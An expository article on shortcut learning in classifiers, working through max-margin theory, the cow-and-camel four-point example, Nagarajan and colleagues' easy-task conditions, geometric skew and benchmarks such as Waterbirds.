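# Shortcut learning when the right feature is simple and fully predictive

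## Why a perfect feature ought to be enough

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a machine-learning model to base its output on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but may not accompany it elsewhere. A common example is a classifier trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a model can classify most of its training pictures correctly from the colour of the ground alone. A model that does this misclassifies a cow on a beach.

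Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) presented this as a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, but it is based on results from real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The same researchers trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps (motion-triggered cameras fixed in the wild). Its error rate was 19.06% at the locations used in training and 41.04% at new ones. Background cannot explain the whole increase, because the error still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%, when they cropped the pictures to the animal.

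In the cow and camel task, the animal's shape is the core feature, which determines the label both in training and in use. The papers also call it the invariant, stable or signal feature. The ground is the shortcut, or spurious feature. It correlates with the label in training, but that correlation can weaken or reverse later. Cows on grass and camels on sand are the majority group, the training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label. Cows on sand and camels on grass are the minority group.

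It is easy to understand why a model relies on the ground if the animals are blurred or half hidden, because the ground then helps identify them. It is much harder to understand if the animal's shape is fully predictive, meaning that shape alone is enough to determine the right label on every example.

### What training minimises

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set out the reasoning. The learner would like a small expected loss over the whole distribution from which examples come, but that distribution is unknown, so the learner minimises the average loss on the training examples instead:

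(1/n) · Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and f(xᵢ) the model's score. Vapnik's analysis assumes that examples come independently from one fixed distribution, so its guarantees don't cover a change in that distribution, such as test images that show cows on beaches when the training images did not.

The simplest model to study is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and takes the sign of the total as its label. With labels of +1 and −1, the margin on an example is the label times the score, which is the total before taking the sign. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a larger margin means the example is further from the boundary. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^−m), and the exponential loss, e^−m, are two common losses that depend only on the margin m. Both keep falling as the margin grows but never reach zero.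 For example, the logistic loss is about 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.31 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5.

This has an odd consequence when the data are linearly separable, that is, when some set of weights gives every training example a positive margin. Doubling those weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing a single prediction. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, so "the classifier with the lowest loss" does not pick out an answer. The max-margin classifier does. It is the solution of

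minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example,

or in words, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Geometrically, its boundary stays as far as possible from the nearest examples. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on either loss approaches the direction of this solution, and so theorists use it to stand for training carried on indefinitely.

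### The argument from information

A shortcut can improve predictions when the core feature doesn't fully determine the target. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which the target Y equals a core variable X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second variable X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best least-squares predictor puts a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. With σ² = 10, the weights are 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂. Using X₂ improves the prediction as long as these relationships hold, because X₂ contains information about Y that X₁ lacks. If the noise between X₁ and Y shrinks to zero while X₁ still varies, so does the weight on X₂.

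The same reasoning covers classification. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, put it formally: if the core feature determines the label, then the label is independent of the shortcut once the core feature is known, so that

P(label | core, shortcut) = P(label | core).

Someone who already knows that the animal is a cow learns nothing more about its species from the grass. The relationship between the animal and its label is also the same in training and in use. A predictor that matched the training distribution exactly would therefore still be correct if every cow and camel swapped backgrounds.

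*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) counts a feature as spurious only if, in training, it carries information about the target that the core feature lacks. Under that definition, no feature can be spurious when the core feature is fully predictive, so the puzzle does not arise. Most work on clean tasks uses a broader definition, which requires only that the feature's correlation with the target can change. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes tasks with a perfectly informative core feature as among the "most canonical cases" of spurious correlation.

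The argument from information shows that the best predictor does not need the shortcut, but it does not show that training will ignore the shortcut. Many different classifiers can label every training example correctly, and some of them give the shortcut considerable weight. How much the trained model relies on the shortcut therefore depends on which of these classifiers training selects.

### Four points

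Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduced the cow and camel task to a data set small enough to solve by hand. The core value equals the label, +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The shortcut takes the value +B for grass or −B for sand, where B is some positive number, and it agrees with the label with probability p, which is at least one half and less than 1. If cows and camels are equally common, the data consist of four points:

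| Picture | Label | Core | Shortcut | Share of examples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | p/2 | w_core + B·w_short |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −B | p/2 | w_core + B·w_short |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −B | (1 − p)/2 | w_core − B·w_short |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +B | (1 − p)/2 | w_core − B·w_short |

The four margins come in two pairs, so the max-margin classifier has only two conditions to meet:

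w_core + B·w_short ≥ 1 (majority group)

w_core − B·w_short ≥ 1 (minority group)

Adding the two conditions cancels w_short and leaves w_core ≥ 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w_core = 1 and w_short = 0, and they meet both conditions. The max-margin classifier is therefore (1, 0), which does not use the ground.

The max-margin conditions depend on which points occur and not on how often, so the probability p does not appear in the calculation. The shortcut can agree with the label on 99 of every 100 examples and still receive no weight. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) repeats a common claim about ERM, that a model trained to minimise the pooled loss exploits every statistical correlation in the training data. That claim does not hold for these four points at the end of training.

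At p = 1 there is no minority group, so the second condition drops out, and the smallest weights that satisfy the first are w_core = 1/(1 + B²) and w_short = B/(1 + B²). The classifier weights animal and ground equally when B = 1, but the ground contributes about 99% of the score when B = 10. Adding a single cow on sand restores the second condition and returns the solution to (1, 0).

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the p = 1 case with a network trained to tell stars from moons. Every training star sat at the top right or bottom left of its image, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network classified by position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the positions varied freely. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. When p is below 1, the minority examples remove this ambiguity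 by showing that the ground does not reliably predict the label.

### The puzzle

Models nevertheless fail on tasks that look about as clean as this one. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the first five digits from the other five in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They passed each image through a fixed random layer that turned it into a list of numbers long enough to make the two classes linearly separable, then added one more number, +B or −B, as a shortcut representing the background. The task meets their five conditions for an easy-to-learn task, the first being a fully predictive core feature. At test time they reversed the shortcut on every example. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as they raised the shortcut's agreement with the label in training from 50% to 100%. The four-point calculation explains only the last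 step of that decline.

Puli and colleagues constructed an example of this failure that is even closer to the four-point data set. Each input has 300 coordinates: one is the label itself, one is a shortcut of size 10 that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the other 298 are random noise. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples, which is worse than chance. Its training loss had fallen to around 10⁻⁹, so optimization had not stalled. A rule that used only the label coordinate would have scored 100% on both sets. Without the noise coordinates, this is the four-point data set with B = 10, whose max-margin solution gives the shortcut no weight.

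Photographs show a similar pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made a data set called Waterbirds by pasting pictures of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network trained by ERM reached 100% training accuracy on every group, meaning every combination of bird type and background. Its test accuracy averaged 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the test accuracy on the group it handled worst, was 60.0%. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, average test accuracy was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Later training methods improved on these results, but they are still hard to reconcile with the argument from information, since a bird's body ought to be enough to tell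 what kind of bird it is.

### Reliance and error

"Leaning on the shortcut" can mean reliance, which is how much a model's output changes when only the shortcut changes, or error, which is a wrong label. A model can rely on the shortcut without making errors.

If training on the four points with B = 1 stops at w_core = 1 and w_short = 0.3, the margin is 1.3 on the majority group and 0.7 on the minority group, so the model classifies every example correctly. Moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its margin by 0.6, but the model still classifies it as a cow. Reversing the shortcut across the whole data set would produce no errors, so the model would look perfectly robust on an accuracy test. If w_short were 1.2 instead, the minority margin would be −0.2 and the model would get every minority example wrong. In general, flipping the shortcut changes the margin by 2B·|w_short|, and on these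 points errors begin once B·|w_short| exceeds w_core.

Relying on the shortcut is a weakness even if it causes no errors yet. Suppose the shortcut was always +1 or −1 in training but takes a new value in use, such as −5. The model with w_short = 0.3 then gives a cow a margin of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and classifies it as a camel. Nagarajan and colleagues consider both this kind of shift and simple reversals, and they attribute a model's vulnerability in both cases to how much it relies on the shortcut. A model can rely on the shortcut without error only because classification depends on the sign of the score. If a model instead predicts a number and is judged by squared error, any deviation from the exact value counts as error.

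The reverse inference also fails, because error can rise after a change of scene for reasons other than the suspected shortcut, as the cropped camera-trap pictures suggest.

### Theorems, experiments and benchmarks

A theorem shows what must happen under its assumptions, but not whether a real task satisfies them. The four-point result is a tiny example. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) is a larger and more recent one. It studies networks learning XOR, where the label depends on whether two inputs match, and proves that the shortcut competes with and eventually suppresses the core feature during training. The paper also states that the mechanism in nonlinear models is not understood even for basic tasks.

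In a controlled experiment, researchers build the data themselves, so they know which feature is core and can change one property at a time. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, generated data with two hidden features and separately varied how well each predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it from the input. Such an experiment can isolate a cause, for the networks and data tried, but it does not always test the case where the core feature is simple and fully predictive. In their main experiments, the core feature predicts the label only 90% of the time, so the ideal classifier also relies somewhat on the shortcut, and they have to subtract that reliance to measure bias.

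Benchmarks such as Waterbirds are the closest to practice but give the least control. Nobody can prove that the core feature in a photograph is fully predictive, because a bird may be partly hidden or its label may be wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports separate results on a "Corrected Waterbirds" with repaired labels, so the original had some labelling errors. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and concluded that some of the benchmarks do not meaningfully measure how well a method works.

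## Conditions that define an easy task, and what breaks when each is dropped

Nagarajan and colleagues built their digit task to satisfy five conditions, each of which rules out one way for ERM to fail. If a classifier still relies on the shortcut when all five hold, it must be failing for some other reason.

The conditions refer to a set of distributions, one for each setting in which the classifier may have to work. Of the classifiers considered, h* has the smallest error in its worst setting. Nagarajan and colleagues define the core features as those that h* uses and treat the rest of the input as the shortcut. Which features are core therefore depends on the settings included. If cows stood on grass in every setting, the ground could be a core feature too.

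| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Fully predictive core | h* makes no errors in any setting | error_D(h*) = 0 for every setting D |
| Stable core | Core values have the same distribution in every setting | P_D(x_core) is the same for every D |
| Independence | Among examples with the same label, the core value gives no information about the shortcut | x_short ⊥ x_core given y, for every D |
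| Two-valued shortcut | The shortcut is a single number with two possible values in training | x_short ∈ {−B, +B} in training |
| Separate coordinates | The input lists the two features side by side | x = (x_core, x_short) |

Because h* must belong to the class of classifiers under study, requiring a fully predictive core is a stronger condition when that class is linear. A linear boundary on the core features alone must then separate the labels. The shortcut has to be two-valued only during training, so it can take new values when the classifier is used. Requiring separate coordinates is slightly stricter than necessary, because rotating the whole input would make no difference to the training methods in the paper.

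For each condition, Nagarajan and colleagues give a small task that breaks it and makes ERM fail. Most of these tasks have only two numbers per example.

### A noisy core

Suppose the core value is Gaussian and centred on the label, x_core ~ N(y, σ_core²), where y is ±1. In training, the shortcut follows x_short ~ N(y, σ_short²), with independent noise. The two classes now overlap, so a rule based on the core alone is sometimes wrong, and the shortcut is a second noisy measurement of the label.

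For one reading x with variance σ², the log of the ratio between its probabilities under the two labels is

log [P(x | +1) / P(x | −1)] = [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / (2σ²) = 2x/σ².

Independent readings add. If the classes are equally common, the best predictor therefore takes the sign of

x_core/σ_core² + x_short/σ_short².

The published formula mistakenly uses σ instead of σ². With standard deviations of 1 for the core feature and 2 for the shortcut, the correct weights are 1 and 0.25.

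Using the shortcut raises accuracy on the training distribution from 84.1% to 86.8%. If the shortcut reverses, so that it centres on −y, accuracy drops to 74.9%, about nine points below the accuracy of the core alone. More training data would not help, because this is already the best predictor for the training distribution. Less noise in the core would help. At σ_core = 0.1 the core's weight is 400 times the shortcut's, and as σ_core approaches zero, the shortcut's relative weight does too.

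A Gaussian shortcut also breaks the two-valued condition, but that doesn't cause the failure. A two-valued shortcut of ±B that agrees with the label with probability p adds ln(p/(1 − p)) to the log odds of the label it points to. At p = 0.9 this is about 2.2, enough to override a core reading with standard deviation 1 if that reading points the other way and lies within 1.1 of zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues point out that several earlier theoretical accounts of shortcut learning depend on the core feature being noisy. Those accounts therefore do not cover easy tasks.

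### A core that moves

Suppose in every setting an animal is a cow if x_core ≥ −0.5 and a camel otherwise. In training, cows have core values of 2 and 3, and camels have −2 and −3. The max-margin boundary falls halfway between the nearest examples, at 0. At test time, the animals are harder to recognise, perhaps because something partly hides them, and their core values are −0.4 for cows and −0.6 for camels. The classifier labels them all camels, so it gets every cow wrong.

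The shortcut has no role in this failure, and a classifier with w_short = 0 makes the same errors.

### A shortcut tied to the core

The independence condition fails if the shortcut is strong exactly where the core is weak. In the example from Nagarajan and colleagues, x_core + x_short equals 1 for every cow and −1 for every camel. Suppose x_short is 0.8 on grass and −0.8 on sand. In (x_core, x_short) coordinates, a barely recognisable cow on grass is then at (0.2, 0.8), and an unmistakable cow on sand is at (1.8, −0.8). Camels are at (−0.2, −0.8) on sand and (−1.8, 0.8) on grass.

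The core determines the label on its own, while both classes appear on both grounds. But a classifier that used only the core would need a weight of 5 to give the faint cows a margin of 1, so ‖w‖² would be 25. The max-margin solution has weights of (1, 1), which give every training example a margin of exactly 1 with ‖w‖² = 2. It misclassifies a faint cow on sand, whose score is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, even though training included faint cows and cows on sand.

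The weights are equal only if cows have core values on both sides of ½. With a shortcut of ±0.3, cows have core values of 0.7 and 1.3, and the max-margin weights become about 1.21 on the core and 0.52 on the shortcut, so the classifier still relies on the ground, but less.

### Many weak shortcuts

The single shortcut in the four-point data set gets no weight, but shortcuts can get weight when there are many of them. Suppose the core is ±1 and always equals the label. Suppose there are also D shortcuts, each ±1, and that shortcut i independently agrees with the label with probability p_i, where every p_i exceeds ½ + c/2 for some constant c > 0. Each shortcut is unreliable, but their sum can have the right sign on every training example. When it does, there is no minority group with respect to the sum, and the max-margin classifier uses it.

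Proposition 1 of the paper makes this precise. For m training examples and large enough D, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖w_short‖ / w_core ≥ c√D / 2.

The proof first shows that the shortcuts can separate the data by themselves. Give each of them a weight of 1/√D, so that the weight vector has length 1. The expected margin on any example is then at least c√D, because each shortcut contributes 2p_i − 1 > c on average. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sum of independent bounded variables strays from its mean, gives a margin of at least

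c√D − √(2 ln(m/δ))

on all m examples at once. This is at least c√D/2 when D ≥ 8 ln(m/δ)/c². The condition printed in the paper, D ≥ (1/2c)√(2 ln(m/δ)), is much weaker and does not follow from the inequality.

The second step combines the two kinds of feature. Let M be the largest margin that the shortcuts can achieve with a weight vector of length 1. The core achieves a margin of exactly 1 with a weight of 1. If the core gets weight α and the shortcuts get the remaining length √(1 − α²), the combined margin is α + M√(1 − α²). This is largest when √(1 − α²)/α = M, which means the shortcut weight vector is M times as long as the core weight. The first step showed that M is at least c√D/2.

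With 1,000 training examples, δ = 0.01 and shortcuts that each agree with the label just over 60% of the time (c = 0.2), the corrected condition requires about 2,300 shortcuts. The printed condition requires only 12, but a vote among 12 such shortcuts would get many of the 1,000 examples wrong. At D = 2,300, the shortcut weights together are at least 4.8 times as large as the core weight. The shortcuts then contribute at least 4.8², or about 23, times as much as the core to the margin on every training example, so reversing them all would make the classifier wrong on all 1,000.

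### Features that share a coordinate

In the last of these tasks, the core equals the label and the shortcut is ±0.5, but the classifier receives the pair (x_core, x_core + x_short). Cows are at (1, 1.5) and (1, 0.5), and camels are at (−1, −1.5) and (−1, −0.5). Both coordinates have the same sign as the label on every example, whatever the correlation between the shortcut and the label.

The condition that determines the solution comes from the cow at (1, 0.5):

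w₁ + 0.5·w₂ ≥ 1.

The smallest weights that satisfy it are (0.8, 0.4), and they give the other cow a margin of 1.4. In terms of the original features the score is

0.8·x_core + 0.4·(x_core + x_short) = 1.2·x_core + 0.4·x_short.

The classifier relies on the shortcut even if the shortcut is pure chance in training. Weights of (1, 0) would avoid this but are slightly larger. Reversing the shortcut within its training range reduces the margin by at most 0.4 and causes no errors. The classifier misclassifies a cow only when the shortcut falls below −3, six times further from zero than any value in training.

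### Information and coverage

A model trained on the shared-coordinate task fails only outside the training range, while a model trained on the task with a tied shortcut fails on new combinations of familiar values. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this kind of difference in theorems about when ERM succeeds.

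They first divide tasks by how much the core feature reveals about the label. A core feature is fully informative if, once it is known, the rest of the input adds nothing about the label in any setting, and partially informative if the rest adds something in at least one setting. The Gaussian core above is partially informative because the shortcut adds information about the label that the core lacks.

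Requiring the core feature to be fully informative is weaker than requiring it to be fully predictive. Ahuja and colleagues allow labels to be flipped at random with some probability q below ½, as long as the flips are independent of every feature. If q = 0.1, no classifier can be right more than 90% of the time, but the core is still fully informative because the shortcut doesn't help predict which labels were flipped. The argument from information applies for any such q, but the core gives the right label every time only when q = 0.

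The theorems then turn on support, meaning the set of values that can occur. Core overlap requires every core value that occurs in use to occur somewhere in training, and shortcut overlap requires the same of the shortcut. Joint overlap requires it of every combination of the two. The frequencies can change freely in all three cases. For linear classifiers with a fully informative core, bounded features and a gap between the core values of the two classes, the results are as follows:

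| What training covers | Result for ERM |
|---|---|
| Not all core values | No algorithm can guarantee success |
| Every combination of core and shortcut | ERM succeeds, even with solutions that rely on the shortcut |
| All core values, but not all shortcut values | ERM fails, and only classifiers that ignore the shortcut are safe |

The impossibility result generalizes the moving core. Many boundaries fit in the gap between the two classes, and the training data do not determine which one is true. Linear regression differs because numerical targets fix the slope of a line, which then extends to any range, whereas a label gives only the side of the boundary an example is on.

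The success result holds because a classifier that is right on every combination that can occur stays right when their frequencies change. Any weights with w_core > B·|w_short| classify the four points correctly. If the shortcut can take arbitrary new values, only w_short = 0 is safe, and the error rate on the four points doesn't distinguish it from the other weights that classify them correctly.

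This theorem seems to contradict the digit experiment. An easy task has joint overlap if p is below 1 and the shortcut takes only its two training values, because the core distribution never changes and, within each label, either shortcut value can occur with any core value. ERM should then succeed when the shortcut reverses, but the max-margin classifier did steadily worse under reversal as the training correlation rose.

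The explanation is that the theorem uses ERM to mean any classifier with the lowest possible error rate over the whole training distribution. The digit classifier made no errors on a finite sample, which is a much weaker condition. When the shortcut reverses, every test example belongs to the training set's minority group, so the errors must come from failing to generalise to minority examples outside the sample. Waterbirds has a similar gap between training and test accuracy on its worst group. The theorem shows what complete coverage would achieve, but not how much data a given training method needs to benefit from it.

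Ahuja and colleagues also used the distinction to explain why invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, works on some tasks and not on others. IRM uses data from several settings to search for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in all of them. On a version of MNIST in which colour carries extra information about noisy labels, IRM reached 67.0% accuracy against 16.8% for ERM. On a version with a fully informative digit, IRM scored 61.5% and ERM 60.3%. IRM does not help on the simple two-feature task because every classifier with no errors is already optimal in every setting. The requirement therefore excludes none of these classifiers, even if more settings are added.

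Their remedy penalises the entropy of the model's output, in practice its variance, to favour classifiers that use less of the input. With this penalty, ERM reached 71.8% on the fully informative version. A model trained with the colours shuffled reached 99.0%, so most of the gap remained.

### When every error implies a shortcut

In all of these examples, the shortcut is given and the question is whether a classifier uses it. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, instead define a shortcut by the errors of a particular model. They define a feature as any property of the input that takes as many values as there are classes, and a core feature as one that has the same value for two inputs exactly when they have the same label.

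For features a and b, S_a is the average score over all pairs of inputs that differ in a and agree in b. A pair scores 1 if the model gives both inputs the same output and 0 if not, minus 1 if the inputs have the same label. S_b is the same average with the two features swapped. Feature a is a shortcut relative to b if S_a < S_b, and the size of the bias is (S_b − S_a)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for a shortcut.

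A model that classifies cows and camels by the ground alone gets a bias of 1, the maximum, as it should. Two cows on different grounds get different outputs but have the same label, so S_ground = −1. A cow and a camel on the same ground get the same output but have different labels, so S_animal = 1.

But Li and colleagues also prove that if a core feature exists and the model's accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, then some feature is a shortcut relative to the core. Their proof uses the model's own output as that feature. Inputs with the same label and different outputs score −1, and inputs with different labels and the same output score 1. (The published proof gives 0 for the second score, which does not affect the conclusion.) The bias is again 1, so a model that misclassifies one image in a million still has the largest possible shortcut.

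This definition is too broad to explain why a model fails. In the moving-core task, the boundary was in the wrong place and the ground was irrelevant, yet under the theorem, the model's own answers still count as a shortcut. Calling them a shortcut only restates that the model made errors. Li and colleagues say that a shortcut should be easy to learn, but their formal definition doesn't include this requirement. To explain how shortcuts arise, they make further assumptions, including that the network already contains separate subnetworks for the core and the shortcut.

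The score is more useful when the researcher names the candidate feature in advance, because it can then show whether a model's errors follow the background more than the animal. But it detects only reliance that changes an output label. The four-point model with weights (1, 0.3) relies on the ground without making errors, so both of its scores are 0 and its measured bias is 0.

### What easy tasks leave out

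Nagarajan and colleagues intended their five conditions as a minimum standard, since any method meant to handle changes of setting should at least work on tasks this simple. Photographs probably violate all five conditions to some degree.

Ahuja and colleagues count most human-labelled data sets as fully informative, reasoning that people label the object and ignore the background. They make an exception for blurred objects, where the labeller may also use the background. They also count the camera-trap pictures as fully informative, assuming that labellers did not need the scene to identify the animal. That assumption may not hold for animals photographed at night or from a distance.

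A stable core is no more realistic, since breeds of cow differ from region to region. Nagarajan and colleagues accept that the condition may look implausible, but they defend it because failure is easier to produce without it, so a failure that occurs even when it holds is more informative. Independence is doubtful too, since long grass hides an animal's legs and open sand does not. A background also consists of thousands of pixels, many of them weakly correlated with the label, so it is closer to the task with many weak shortcuts than to a single number with two values.

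Easy tasks differ from image classification by more than the condition on coordinates suggests. A linear classifier on an easy task receives the core features already computed, while an image network has to compute both the animal's shape and the colour of the ground from the same pixels. One may be much easier to compute than the other, and none of the five conditions covers this difference in difficulty.

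A failure on photographs is therefore hard to attribute, because it may come from any of these departures or from the geometric and statistical skews, which can cause failure even when all five conditions hold. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that the two skews probably account for every failure of linear models trained by gradient descent on easy tasks. They expect many other causes in deep networks and real data, and question whether a single remedy could address all of them.

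## Theory of the max-margin solution

On the four-point data set, the smallest weights use only the core feature, so the max-margin classifier avoids the shortcut. This result depends on where the four points lie, and small changes to the data can undo it.

### Where gradient descent ends up

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues holds for any linearly separable data set, any starting point and any sufficiently small fixed step size. After t steps the weights are

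w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every data set. The first term keeps growing, so it eventually determines the direction of the weights.

The exponential loss makes it easy to see why the max-margin solution appears here. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^−m, where m is its margin, so an example with a margin of 20 counts about 22,000 times as much as one with a margin of 30. Late in training, almost the whole gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, so the weights become a positive combination of those examples, which is the form of the max-margin solution.

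Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow. Over t training steps, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

The theorem has limits. If the model has an intercept, gradient descent keeps it small along with the other weights, which the usual max-margin problem does not do. Losses that fall off more slowly than an exponential can lead to a different solution. Soudry and colleagues also say that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight, change the outcome, although Puli and colleagues cite later proofs of a similar max-margin tendency for Adam. *Position* (2026), an essay on the role of ideas in machine-learning research, cites a 2020 extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous neural networks. In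 these networks, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant.

### Why the smallest weights can include the shortcut

The max-margin problem minimises the length of the weight vector, regardless of which features will stay reliable. A core-only classifier needs a large enough weight on the core feature to give a margin of 1 to the example with the weakest core value. If the shortcut can add to that example's margin, a classifier that uses both features may have a shorter weight vector.

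Take the cow and camel task with B = 2, and suppose the few animals on the unusual ground happen to be very easy to recognise:

| Picture | Label | Core | Shortcut | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +2 | w_core + 2·w_short |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −2 | w_core + 2·w_short |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +4 | −2 | 4·w_core − 2·w_short |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −4 | +2 | 4·w_core − 2·w_short |

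The core feature is still fully predictive, and a weight of 1 on it alone separates the classes with the required margin. But the max-margin solution also uses the shortcut, with w_core = 0.4 and w_short = 0.3. Both margins are then exactly 1 (0.4 + 0.6 and 1.6 − 0.6), and the weight vector has length √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5, half that of the core-only classifier.

A cow with a core value of 1 on sand scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it a camel. Training did not penalise this error because every cow on sand in the training set had a core value of 4. Adding any number of similar cows would not change the solution. If each class also had one minority example with a core value of ±1, the solution would return to (1, 0), because the conditions would then include both w_core − 2·w_short ≥ 1 and w_core + 2·w_short ≥ 1.

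The result also holds when the weights are measured by the sum of their absolute values rather than their Euclidean length. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which updates one weight at a time, leads to the separator with the smallest such sum. In this example that separator is also (0.4, 0.3), with a sum of 0.7, compared with 1 for the core feature alone.

The size of the shortcut matters, because a larger feature can have the same effect with a smaller weight. With B = 0.5, the solution becomes (0.8, 0.4). The classifier still relies on the ground, but the cow on sand with a core value of 1 now scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and gets the right label.

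### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let w_min be the smallest weights on the non-shortcut features that give every minority example a margin of at least 1, and let w_all be the smallest that do so for the whole training set. The data have a geometric skew when the ratio

r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖

is well below 1. In the example above, the minority group needs a core weight of only 1/4 and the whole set needs 1, so r = 0.25. In the original four-point data set both need 1, so r = 1 and there is no skew.

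For an easy-to-learn task with B = 1, the informal version of their Theorem 1 states that the max-margin classifier satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_short ≤ 1/r − 1.

For other values of B, the quantity to bound is B·w_short, the shortcut's contribution to the score.

The upper bound holds because the shortcut adds B·w_short to every majority margin but subtracts the same amount from every minority margin. The other features must therefore contribute at least 1 + B·w_short to each minority margin, which requires weights of length at least (1 + B·w_short)·‖w_min‖. The max-margin weights cannot be longer than w_all, which already separates the data, so 1 + B·w_short is at most 1/r. With no skew, r = 1, so the shortcut gets no weight.

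For the lower bound, Nagarajan and colleagues construct a classifier that uses the shortcut. A shortcut weight of 1/B gives the majority group a margin of 1 from the shortcut alone, but lowers the minority group's margin by 1. The other features therefore have weights 2·w_min, which add 2 to the minority group's margin and bring it to 1. The full weight vector has length √(1/B² + 4‖w_min‖²). This construction works only if w_min also keeps the majority examples on the correct side of the boundary, and the full theorem uses a version of w_min that does.

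A classifier that barely used the shortcut would need longer weights. Where the shortcut contributes B·w_short, the other features must supply at least 1 − B·w_short on every example, and that takes a length of at least (1 − B·w_short)·‖w_all‖. Since the max-margin weights are no longer than the constructed ones,

B·w_short ≥ 1 − √(4r² + 1/(B‖w_all‖)²).

w_short is positive under the further condition that the minority group needs less than about half as much weight length as the majority group.

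This inequality comes from the proof. The published informal version has r instead of r², which makes it weaker than necessary, and it omits the last term, without which it can be false. For example, if the four-point data set has B = 1 and no minority group, then r = 0 and the informal bound requires w_short to be at least 1, but the actual value is 1/2. Nagarajan and colleagues say that the full bound is useful only if the shortcut is large or the other features need large weights.

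Even where they hold, the bounds are loose:

| r | Lower bound on B·w_short | Upper bound on B·w_short |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | negative | 1 |
| 0.9 | negative | 0.11 |

In the B = 2 example, the true value of B·w_short is 0.6. The informal bounds place it between 0 and 3, and the sharper inequality raises the lower end to 0.29. When r is between 0.25 and 0.5, the informal bounds allow both a classifier that ignores the shortcut and one that depends on it heavily. Nagarajan and colleagues say they did not aim for tight bounds. The theorem is more informative about the direction of the effect. Reliance on the shortcut must disappear as r approaches 1, and it must become substantial as r approaches 0 if the shortcut is large enough.

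### Why a small group should be easier to separate

The theorem takes r as given. Adding examples can only add conditions, so ‖w_min‖ is never larger than ‖w_all‖, but it need not be much smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues assume it is much smaller because they observed the required norm growing with the number of examples on image data. They do not prove that it must grow, but they guess that it does because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

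The B = 2 example shows how this could work. Suppose one animal in ten is hard, with a core value of size 1, and the rest have a core value of size 4, whatever ground they stand on. This task meets all five conditions for an easy task. A training set with 1,000 majority examples will almost certainly include some hard animals. With only five minority examples, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them is hard, in which case the max-margin solution is (0.4, 0.3). With 50 minority examples, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

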